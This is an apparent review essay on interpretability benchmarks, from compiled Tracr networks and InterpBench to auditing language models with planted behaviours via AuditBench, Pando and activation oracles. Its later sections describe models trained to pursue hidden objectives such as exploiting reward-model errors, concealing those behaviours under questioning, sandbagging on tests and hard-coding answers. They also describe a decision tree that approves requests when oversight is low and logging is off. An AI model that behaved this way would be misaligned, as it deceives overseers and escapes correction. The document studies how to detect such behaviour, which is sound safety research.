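A good test needs many programs, and RASP is awkward to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) contains 121 programs, some written by language models, along with their compiled networks. Each program had to run, match an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's own validator and compile. The compiled network then had to give the right outputs on the same inputs. The last checks matter because Tracr does not convert every valid program into an equivalent network, so a program may not correctly describe the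 network compiled from it.

In 2024, GPT-4-turbo wrote 57 of 101 test programs correctly, mostly the simpler ones, with up to five attempts at each. It solved 96% of the same tasks in Python. Language models have become far better at programming since then, so writing the programs is probably no longer the main obstacle.

### Why compiled networks are too easy to read

A compiled network looks very little like a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero. A method that returned every component with non-zero weights would get frac_prevs right. None of the network's features share dimensions by lying in overlapping directions (superposition), whereas researchers believe features in real language models do. Each variable has its own labelled coordinate, so a person can follow the program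 by looking at the activations.

Lindner and colleagues describe success on compiled networks as a minimum bar. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that these simpler networks are still good for testing, because a method that can interpret trained transformers should be able to interpret them too. If so, a method that fails on compiled networks cannot interpret trained ones. But Lindner and colleagues note that a method might depend on a property that compiled networks lack, and so could fail on them despite working on real models.

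*Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability* also tried to make its networks more realistic by compressing them. It trained a projection of the residual stream into fewer dimensions and kept all the other weights fixed. The frac_prevs network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14, and it dropped the tokens it didn't need. A compressed sorting network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original (their cosine similarity was around 0.8). It stored each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled version used a separate dimension for each possible position. Even this light training had changed the mechanism, so the program was no longer an exact reference for checking explanations of the network.

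### Training a network to follow the program

InterpBench avoids this problem by training networks from scratch while forcing them to keep the program's structure. Its basic tool is an interchange intervention, in which the tester runs a network on one input (the base) but replaces a chosen component's output with its output on another input (the source). For example, with x, a, c, x as the base and x, x, x, x as the source, replacing the output of MLP 1 in the frac_prevs network makes Attention 2 average 1, 1, 1, 1, so the answer at the last position changes from 1/2 to 1.

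Interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses such swaps as training examples. The compiled network H serves as the model to imitate. The tester decides in advance which part of the new network L will play the role of each component V in H, and writes this mapping as Π(V). Training then makes the two networks respond alike when the same swap happens in both. For base b and source s, it minimises

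IIT loss = Σ Loss(IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(L, b, s, Π(V)))

where IntInv is the network's output after the swap.

IIT's weakness is that it never intervenes on the parts of L that have no counterpart in H. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with the function 3x + 2 and a network of three nodes, only one of which is mapped. Suppose the mapped node A outputs 3x + 2, B outputs x, C outputs −x, and the network returns their sum. For a base input of 1, the network returns the correct answer, 5. Replacing A's value with its value for a source input of 5 gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, which the program would also give, so the IIT loss is zero. But replacing only B's value in the same way changes the output from 5 to 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. B therefore affects the output even though the answer key excludes it from the circuit, and an explainer that correctly reported B would be marked wrong.

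Strict IIT (SIIT) adds a penalty for this. It swaps an unmapped component U and requires the output to remain the correct answer for the base input, y_b:

Strictness loss = Σ Loss(y_b, IntInv(L, b, s, U))

In the example, the loss would penalise the change from 5 to 9. A third term keeps the network accurate when nothing is swapped. For later models, Gupta and colleagues changed the strictness loss to swap a random half of the unmapped components at once. If components were swapped one at a time, two of them could hold copies of the same information, and swapping either alone would have no effect.

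### What InterpBench contains

InterpBench has 86 networks, 85 of which follow compiled RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The remaining network follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had proposed for GPT-2, an early language model. This network identifies indirect objects. For example, after "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to", the next word should be "Ann". InterpBench's networks have up to four attention heads per layer, compared with one or two in most compiled networks, so that some heads can be left out of the circuit.

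On held-out inputs, the 16 networks used in the main evaluation always gave the same answer as the compiled network after mapped components were swapped, and swapping unmapped components never changed their answer. Most of the 69 networks added later fall just short of 100% on at least one of these two measures. In networks trained with plain IIT, unmapped components clearly affected the output.

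The weights of SIIT networks also look much more natural than those of compiled networks. For frac_prevs, Gupta and colleagues compared each network's weight distribution with that of an ordinarily trained network. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the SIIT one. This is weak evidence of realism, since shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy the network without changing their distribution. Better evidence is that a circuit-discovery method behaved similarly on SIIT and ordinary networks. When the researchers removed the parts that the method left out of the circuit, at a range of settings, the resulting accuracies correlated at 0.80 between SIIT and ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 between compiled and ordinary ones.

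A compiled network follows its program by construction, but the evidence that an SIIT network does so is that it passed a large number of swaps, so its answer key is less certain. Gupta and colleagues also replaced all the components outside the circuit with their average values at the same time. This should have made little difference if the circuit alone produced the output. On the 14 main networks that sort inputs into categories, accuracy ranged from 63% to 100%. On frac_prevs, where an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the original, accuracy fell to zero. Allowing an error of 0.25 raised it to 84%, but that is a very loose standard for a fraction between 0 and 1.

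Gupta and colleagues explain that averaging many components at once can push activations outside their normal range, and they expect real models to have the same problem. The strictness loss also allows unmapped components to make a constant contribution. For both reasons, the circuit in the answer key does not reliably reproduce the network's behaviour on its own, so an explanation method may be justified in including extra components.

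### How circuit-discovery methods did

Gupta and colleagues ran five methods on the 16 main networks. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backwards from the output, cutting one edge at a time and restoring it if the output changes too much. Subnetwork probing, which has separate versions for nodes and edges, learns a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients, the rates at which the output responds to small changes, to estimate the effect of cutting each edge, for all edges at once. The fifth method, EAP with integrated gradients, averages these rates along a path between two inputs.

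ACDC clearly beat the node version of subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, using circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, found little difference between the two methods. Such circuits are doubtful as ground truth. In GPT-2, for example, the standard circuit for the indirect-object task omits the first MLP, even though swapping that MLP's output changed the answer 99.9% of the time.

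ACDC's advantage over the edge version was statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03) but tiny. A random ACDC score would beat a random score from the edge version about 54% of the time. With ten pairs of methods to compare, one result at that level could easily be chance. ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients did not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.10), while plain EAP did much worse than the others.

Plain EAP may have failed more because of the benchmark than because of the method. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right answer, which ordinary training doesn't do. They describe InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, in which a method that fails on such small networks will not be faithful on large ones. That doesn't follow if the method fails because of how the test networks were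 trained.

### A circuit finder trained on known circuits

Known circuits can also serve as training data. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) treat each transformer as a graph and train a graph neural network to predict which edges belong to the circuit. Once trained, the network can be applied to a transformer it hasn't seen, whereas the other methods start again for each transformer.

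Before training, Tan and colleagues checked InterpBench for duplicates so that the same circuit would not appear in both training and test data. They dropped 48 networks because their circuits were identical to those of 8 others, and one more because the released model was defective. Many of the programs apply a function such as a cosine or a square root to each element, and all of these need just one MLP, so their circuits are identical. InterpBench's 86 networks therefore provide far fewer than 86 independent tests. New networks were also hard to make. Of 30 further TracrBench programs that Tan and colleagues tried, only 8 produced a usable network, and in 21 cases the trained network failed to reproduce the program.

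The researchers trained the finder on 25 networks and tested it on 16. Its median AUROC was 0.946, or 0.926 when edges could not exchange information with their neighbours in the graph. These figures come from curves drawn at ten fixed circuit sizes, where the finder scored slightly higher than ACDC. When the researchers used every available threshold instead, ACDC scored highest. The table gives the medians for the second evaluation, along with precision (the share of returned edges that are correct) and recall (the share of correct edges that are returned) for circuits no larger than the true one.

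| Method | AUROC, all thresholds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained circuit finder | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The trained finder missed more than half of the true edges despite an AUROC of 0.95. This can happen because true edges are rare, at 5.7% of the total in the median case. For example, a network might have 262 edges, 15 of them true, and a method might rank all 15 in its top 30, evenly mixed with false ones. The method's AUROC would be about 0.97, since nearly all the false edges rank lower. But about half of its top 15 edges would be false, and someone who wants to read the circuit needs to know that error rate.

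Plain EAP, which clearly did worst in 2024, is close to the top here. The two studies used different sets of networks and different ways of turning scores into circuits, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. I would not choose between the leading methods on this evidence, because there are only 16 test networks and the ranking changes with how the curve is drawn.

### Compilers for full-sized models, and networks trained to be sparse

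Recent compilers can put known mechanisms inside real language models. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, adds exact arithmetic circuits to pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, without training. With these circuits, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B scored 99.17% on six-digit sums and products, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B scored 100%. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) embeds a small trained network in a larger host, and describes related compilers that put a processor or a file system into Qwen models. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) writes the weights directly from explanations, without a programming language.

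Sah built the circuits to make models better at arithmetic, but they would also make an interesting test of circuit-discovery methods, which would have to find a known calculator among billions of learned weights. The test might be too easy, because Sah widens the residual stream and puts the circuit in the new dimensions, with no connections to the old ones inside the original weight matrices. Tracr's models are tidy in a similar way, on a smaller scale. The host model also keeps any arithmetic it had already learned, so the compiled circuit may not be the only correct answer.

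Another approach is to train networks that are simple enough to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. They then pruned each network to the smallest circuit that could still do a given task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall performance. The circuit for closing a string with the correct quotation mark, single or double, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two types, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

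One of their circuits is a lot like frac_prevs. To determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, an attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. This average shrinks as the list gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the network would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. A network trained on real code had learned much the same operation that Tracr builds, which is some evidence that compiled programs are not completely artificial.

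These circuits are weaker answer keys than compiled ones. Gao and colleagues found them by pruning, which is itself a circuit-discovery method, and interpreting each of the three they studied closely took a researcher about a day. They have not managed to keep the networks readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for explanations of single weights without choosing a task first, which might eventually reduce the dependence on pruning.

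### Many tasks, and more than one correct circuit

InterpBench networks are tiny, and each performs only one task. A language model performs thousands of tasks with the same components, so an explanation method has to separate what matters for one task from everything else, which InterpBench can't test. Gupta and colleagues say it is also unsuitable for sparse autoencoders, because a network with one small task has too few features to need superposition. They suggest training networks that carry out many circuits at once, which seems to me the most useful next step, ahead of adding more single-task programs.

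A harder problem is that the answer key lists one circuit, while a network might have several that are equally good. Different mechanisms can compute the same function, as the Clock and Pizza networks showed. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One checks for the pair in a single rule, and the other checks each letter separately and combines the results. Their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters. Here the tester can tell the mechanisms apart because each is in its own network and the compiler records how it works.

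If a network contained two circuits that could each produce the right output, a method that found one would be marked wrong if the answer key listed only the other. Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) avoids this problem by training everything outside the chosen circuit to have no effect on the output. Ordinary training doesn't do this, so duplicate circuits and parallel routes may be common in real models.

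Even on InterpBench, Tan and colleagues found that the node version of subnetwork probing preserved a network's behaviour better than their trained finder but was worse at identifying the edges of its listed circuit. They know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Testers working with full-sized language models therefore usually plant a behaviour instead.

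## Language models with a planted behaviour: what the tools found

To plant a behaviour, testers train an ordinary language model until it does something they have chosen, such as inventing citations when a user asks for sources on AI safety. They call the result a model organism. An investigator who doesn't know what they chose then examines the model and reports what it does. The investigator can be a person or another language model, and the test compares its success with and without a particular tool:

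uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

The comparison is necessary because some behaviours are obvious. Anyone who chats with a model that flatters every user will notice the flattery, so a tool that correctly reports it adds nothing.

### From image trojans to hidden objectives

Researchers tested explanation methods on image classifiers with planted behaviours before they tried this on language models. A trojan is a planted link between a trigger and a wrong answer. The tester puts the trigger into a few training images, changes their labels and trains the network on them. *What Do You See?* (2020) used such triggers as the known correct answer when checking heat maps. If a small patch makes the network misclassify a photograph, a faithful heat map should highlight the patch.

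Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network label it "bullfrog", and a fork that was naturally part of the scene could make it choose "cicada". Other triggers changed the style of the whole image. The researchers tested 16 attribution methods on pictures with a visible patch, and most struggled to beat an edge detector, which does not examine the network.

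Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that generate or search for images that push the network towards the wrong answer, and so need no pictures of the trigger. A thousand people, in groups of 100, looked at the results and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method got people above 50%. None of the methods worked for the style triggers. A later contest, *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), produced a new record on this benchmark but described trojans as only a basic sanity check. Casper and colleagues also suspected that trojans are easier to find than real faults, since planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer.

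In 2025, Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model. The model exploited errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and hid this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model without knowing what had been planted, and three found the objective. In a different audit, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

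Finding an objective is harder than finding the behaviours it produces. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a public replica of the 2025 model with a small add-on that makes a model describe its own planted behaviours. They had trained the add-on on hundreds of models whose planted behaviours were known. In answer to 100 general questions, the replica reported 16 of its 52 behaviours with the add-on and 2 without it. It never stated that it was trying to raise its reward-model score.

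### AuditBench: an automated investigator

Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the investigator and gave it many models to examine. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy. One behaviour is to favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is to praise everything Anthropic's researchers show the model but treat other users normally. Some copies learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to reveal its behaviour under questioning, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

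The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under test, and in most configurations it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. Each tool gets 16 runs on each of the 56 models, for a total of 896 investigations per tool. A run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success, so the score is a poor measure of how often the investigator is wrong.

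| What the investigator has besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, with no chat format. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Prefilling forces the model's answer to start with chosen words. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results together. The same techniques did not improve results when used one prompt at a time.

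User sampling exposed the model that praises Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write the user's part, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like those in its training data. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. This worked in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model, while none of the white-box tools helped.

White-box tools did worse overall. Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes, and a direction meant to increase honesty cut the success rate by 13 points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles were among the strongest white-box tools and beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On the hardest models, white-box tools made the investigator slightly worse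 on average.

Some tools helped much more on particular models than these averages suggest. One model argued against regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific AI laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features about governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

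Shenoy and colleagues later ran the same test on their add-on and reported 59% success, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box one. Their baselines differ from those in the current version of AuditBench, so the 59% can't be ranked against the 58.0% in the table.

### Why evidence from a tool goes unused

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the investigator, by checking whether their raw outputs pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but failed to help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

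One reason is that the investigator hardly used some tools. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. With prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose.

Other tools misled the investigator. Petri's conversations more than doubled the number of runs that found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users, from 17 of 64 to 41. But runs that identified strong concern for animals fell from 60 to 37. Investigators that had read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri. Honesty steering had a worse effect, because steered models often reported faults they did not have.

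Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a similar failure. They planted a bias in a medical model that made it choose more aggressive treatment for young patients. Investigators that could only chat with the model partly identified the bias. With honesty steering added, the model invented a lithium prescription for a patient who was taking valproic acid. In one steered run, the investigator spent its whole budget on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium. The investigator did not test the effect of the patient's age in any of the steered runs, and they all got the lowest possible score.

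It can also be hard to get from good evidence to the right hypothesis. For a model that cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator saw these features but then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

A low AuditBench score therefore applies to a tool as used by a particular investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the advantage of scaffolding to shrink as investigators become more capable, and the gap for SAEs may shrink too.

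### Pando: a decision tree in every model

A tool that improves an investigation may have detected something in the activations, or may only have prompted the model to reveal what good questioning would have revealed anyway. *Pando* calls this the elicitation confounder. The medical models show how much an investigation can depend on what a model writes. Wang and colleagues found that when these models gave a biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time, sex 44% and age 9%. Investigators with chat alone did best on race and worst on age.

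Pando deals with this by controlling the models' statements about themselves. It trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, each to follow a different decision tree over ten named fields. The trees determine whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request to an AI system violates a policy.

One example tree for the policy task uses three of the ten fields. It answers "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and estimated risk is above 70 out of 100. If a request meets these conditions with a risk of 90, raising the user's trust score from 22 to 95 would not change the answer, because the tree does not use the other seven fields.

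A third of the models learned to give only the answer. Another third learned to add the true reason, which for this request is low oversight, no logging and a risk above 70. The rest learned to give the correct answer with a false reason taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the first. Here the false reason is that the user is unauthorised, the request is complex and the trust score is below 50. All three statements are true, which makes the explanation plausible, but none of them affects the answer.

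The investigator sees the model's answers to ten random inputs and one tool's output on those inputs. A language model (GPT-5.1) writes the rule it thinks the model follows. Another (GPT-4.1) applies that rule to 90 new inputs, and the score is the share of the model's answers it predicts correctly.

Ten examples are plenty for a small tree but far too few for a large one. A tree that tests three fields has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, each with its own answer. If all the paths are equally likely, ten random examples will miss a given path with probability (7/8)¹⁰, or 26%, so they will miss about two of the eight on average. With four fields, they will miss more than 8 of the 16 paths on average. Investigators with no tool averaged 94% on trees with one field but 57% on trees with four.

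### How much a tool could add

Pando also gives a mathematical limit on how much a tool can help predict the model's next answer. Adding the tool's output to the examples and the model's own explanation raises the best achievable accuracy by at most the square root of half the new information in that output. "New" means information about the next answer that the examples, the explanation and the next input don't already provide.

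If the output contains nothing new, there can be no gain, so a white-box tool can add nothing to a full and truthful self-explanation. If the output contains 0.02 nats of new information, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. A nat is a unit of information, and a yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.69 nats.

The limit applies to a perfect reasoner, though. A real investigator can still benefit from a tool that contains no new information if the tool draws attention to something the investigator missed in the examples.

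### What helped in Pando

The table shows the average share of new answers predicted correctly, with 240 models in each column. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two percentage points either way.

| What the investigator has besides ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
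| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| No language model, only a search for trees that fit the examples | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

The gradient method measures how strongly the model's preference for "yes" over "no" responds to small changes in each field. RelP calculates a modified version of this score. Both methods beat the examples alone in all three columns. The paper's summary reports gains of 3 to 5 points when explanations are absent or false, but RelP's lead was largest, at 6.4 points, for the models that explained themselves truthfully. Asking those models for the explanation worked better still, and white-box access beat asking only when the explanation was missing or false. The logit lens, SAEs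 and circuit tracing never gave a reliable gain.

The tree search in the last row uses no model internals, but it starts with the information that the rule is a tree. It did about as well as plain gradients, so a better reasoner could have made much of the same improvement from the ten examples alone. White-box access looks better on a second measure, the F1 score between the fields named in the investigator's rule and those in the real tree. For models without explanations, RelP reached 78%, against 68% for the tree search and 62% for the examples alone. RelP therefore seems to reveal which fields matter. The gain in accuracy is smaller because the investigator still has to work out the thresholds and how the fields combine.

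Single runs are unreliable. Wang and colleagues ran the RelP investigator five times on a model that says "yes" to any car from 2010 or earlier, and it found the rule every time. On a model with a three-field tree, it gave a different incorrect rule in each of five runs, with accuracy ranging from 47% to 87%.

### Why gradients worked better

For 80 car-buying models, the researchers then examined how much of the variation in each tool's scores for five fields came from which field was scored, the field's value, and whether the field was in the tree. Only the last helps an investigator find the rule.

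Whether a field was in the tree explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores, 19% for plain gradients and 2% for the logit lens. Which field it was explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, so the logit lens tends to give a field like "brand" much the same score whether or not the model uses it. One way of ranking SAE features had the same problem. Another, which weighted the features by their gradients, avoided it but still responded to almost nothing useful.

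The researchers conclude that gradients follow the model's decision, while the other tools mostly pick up its representation of the task. A model has to represent the car's brand to read the description, so finding "brand" in its activations does not show that brand affects the answer. They also had an AI agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these methods, but after 78 experiments it had beaten RelP's accuracy by only one or two points.

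### Whether an activation oracle knows when it is wrong

Activation oracles answer in confident prose whether they are right or wrong. To use one in an audit, an investigator needs a calibrated confidence score, meaning answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Checking calibration takes many questions with definite answers. Models trained to keep a secret word can supply these questions.

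*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles based on models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Each oracle was tested on 20 target models that play Taboo, the game from Karvonen and colleagues' demonstration, each with its own secret word. The target model processed a prompt such as "Hint me", and the oracle received its activations and a question about the word. There were 6,000 trials per oracle, using 100 prompts and three ways of asking for each target model.

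*Building Better Activation Oracles* raises the problem of oracles that only reconstruct the text. Such an oracle will get the secret word wrong, because the text never contains it. Without the activations, no method could be right more than one time in 20.

The table gives the range across the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. AUROC here measures how well the confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 means chance.

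| Where the confidence score comes from | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" among five labels | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
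| Scores for each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence does not show how reliable its answer is. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Another was asked about the word "blue" in two trials and gave 100% confidence both times, though only one answer was correct. Repeated sampling was more informative. When the researchers sampled 20 answers in each trial, the correct answer came up 75% of the time in one and the incorrect answer came up 10% of the time in the other.

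Scoring a list of possible words also raised accuracy, more than doubling it on two of the oracles. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers were words like "secret" or "password", or were blank. In a third to a half of those cases, the oracle still gave the real word the highest score on the list. Someone looking for an unknown objective has no such list, so Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling repeatedly and checking the answers with the most agreement first.

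*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that training an oracle on secret-word models to make it better at reading them can instead make it worse, leaving it with blind spots for particular concepts. Even without such training, accuracy varied about tenfold from one secret word to another, so an oracle's average accuracy over 20 words is a poor predictor of its accuracy on a new one.

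### What the tester knows, and what nobody knows

If an SAE feature for AI regulation is active, a tester who planted the behaviour can confirm that the model argues against regulation, but not that this feature causes it to. Pando's answer key is more detailed and lists exactly which fields affect the answer, but Pando does not claim that Gemma stores anything like a tree.

The secret-word models have the same limit. Torrielli and colleagues knew each word but not where the model held it, so they had to try different layers. For one 27-billion-parameter model, the oracle was right 6% of the time using activations from halfway through the network and 41% using those from three-quarters of the way through. If a tool claimed to have found the word's exact location, there would be no known answer to check the claim against.

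A model trained to have a behaviour may not reliably show it. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that each of their Llama models showed its planted behaviour more often than the original Llama did. They also released smaller versions based on Qwen3-14B. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, wanted to use these for a different detection method, but first required each model to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. Only 7 of the 13 models they screened passed, and those that failed included the models meant to flatter users and to favour Russia. An investigator who finds nothing in such a model may have a working tool but too little behaviour to detect.

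Training can also add unintended behaviours. While checking an early version of AuditBench, the researchers noticed that some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's reply too, which happened in 20% of the transcripts sampled. They traced this to a mistake in the training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. Before the fix, an investigator who reported this real and reproducible fault would have been marked wrong. The original Llama also has its own quirks, which are still not in the answer key.

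### Where the two benchmarks agree and clash

The logit lens and SAEs add little on average in both AuditBench and Pando. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one setup, since AuditBench uses a 70-billion-parameter model with subtle habits and Pando uses a 2-billion-parameter model with yes-or-no rules.

The results of AuditBench and Pando seem to conflict on how best to examine a model that hides its behaviour. The best tools in AuditBench are black-box, even though its models are trained not to reveal their behaviour. In Pando, when the model's explanations are missing or false, the best tool is RelP, which is white-box. Much of the difference comes from how many questions the investigator can ask. AuditBench's best tools run up to 100 prompts at a time and the investigator can follow up on anything odd, while Pando allows ten fixed examples and no follow-up. With only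 three examples, RelP's lead over using the examples alone grew to about 10 points for models with missing or false explanations, and it shrank with more examples.

The tasks also differ. Pando's investigator knows that the rule involves some of ten named fields, so a ranking of the fields nearly gives the answer. AuditBench's investigator has to come up with the hypothesis, and a ranking of input words would not reveal that a model secretly promotes Russian interests. AuditBench did not test gradient methods, and Pando did not test activation oracles or scaffolded prompting, so no result shows how the best method on either benchmark would perform on the other.

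*Pando* criticises AuditBench for not limiting black-box questions, because without a limit it is hard to tell whether a tool has read anything from inside the model. The objection is fair if the aim is to test an explanation method. It matters less to a company deciding whether to release a model, because the company only needs to find the behaviour and can ask as many questions as it likes.

Neither benchmark shows whether the tools would find behaviours that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this unclear for auditing games in general, and one result from Shenoy and colleagues is a reason for caution. Their tool, a trained add-on, was much better at reporting recent changes to a model than behaviours that were already there. When they added one of two AuditBench behaviours after training the add-on, the model described it in 22% of its answers for one behaviour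 and 26% for the other. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviour was in the model before they trained the add-on.

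## How the planting method changes the test result

Shenoy and colleagues' add-on may have been better at reporting recent changes because fine-tuning leaves traces in a model besides the planted behaviour. Testers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model on thousands of texts about one subject, which researchers call narrow fine-tuning. A tool might find the behaviour only by detecting traces of this training, and it could then miss a behaviour that arose another way. Planting can also damage a model, and a tool that fails on a damaged model might have worked on an undamaged one.

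### Traces of the training on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such marks in 33 models with planted behaviours. These were built from language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Others were trained to give bad medical or financial advice or to play Taboo.

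The researchers ran each model and its original on the opening words of 10,000 ordinary web texts. They subtracted one set of activations from the other at the middle layer and averaged the results:

δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

δ revealed the training subject even when the texts were about other things, which suggests that training on false baking facts changed more than how the model handles baking. The researchers read δ with Patchscope, a technique that inserts it into a short prompt and records which words the model then predicts. For the baking model, these words included "culinary". Across the different types of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject. Steering with δ had a similar effect, and the baking model began a method for baking a cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

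The researchers then gave these results to an investigator, GPT-5, which could also ask the model five questions. It identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An investigator with fifty questions but no access to δ did so for 39%. This standard was lenient, since naming the topic was enough for the false-fact models. Under a stricter standard that required a grade of at least 4 out of 5, the rates were 30% and 1%.

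Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training text is about the same subject, so a model can reduce its errors by representing that subject whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of each of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. For example, if the fine-tuned activation is (3, 1), the original is (1, 2), and δ points along the first coordinate, the result is (1, 1). The replacement made all three models worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. The third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse, but about as much as when the researchers replaced unrelated directions.

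Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A tool that depends on δ could therefore do very well on planted behaviours but fail on behaviours a model picked up during broad training.

Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the traces. The false-fact models had 40,000 training documents each, and adding 4,000 web texts made a large difference. With 40,000 added, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5. But the models also learned the false facts less well, most clearly Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the drop may have come from a weaker behaviour.

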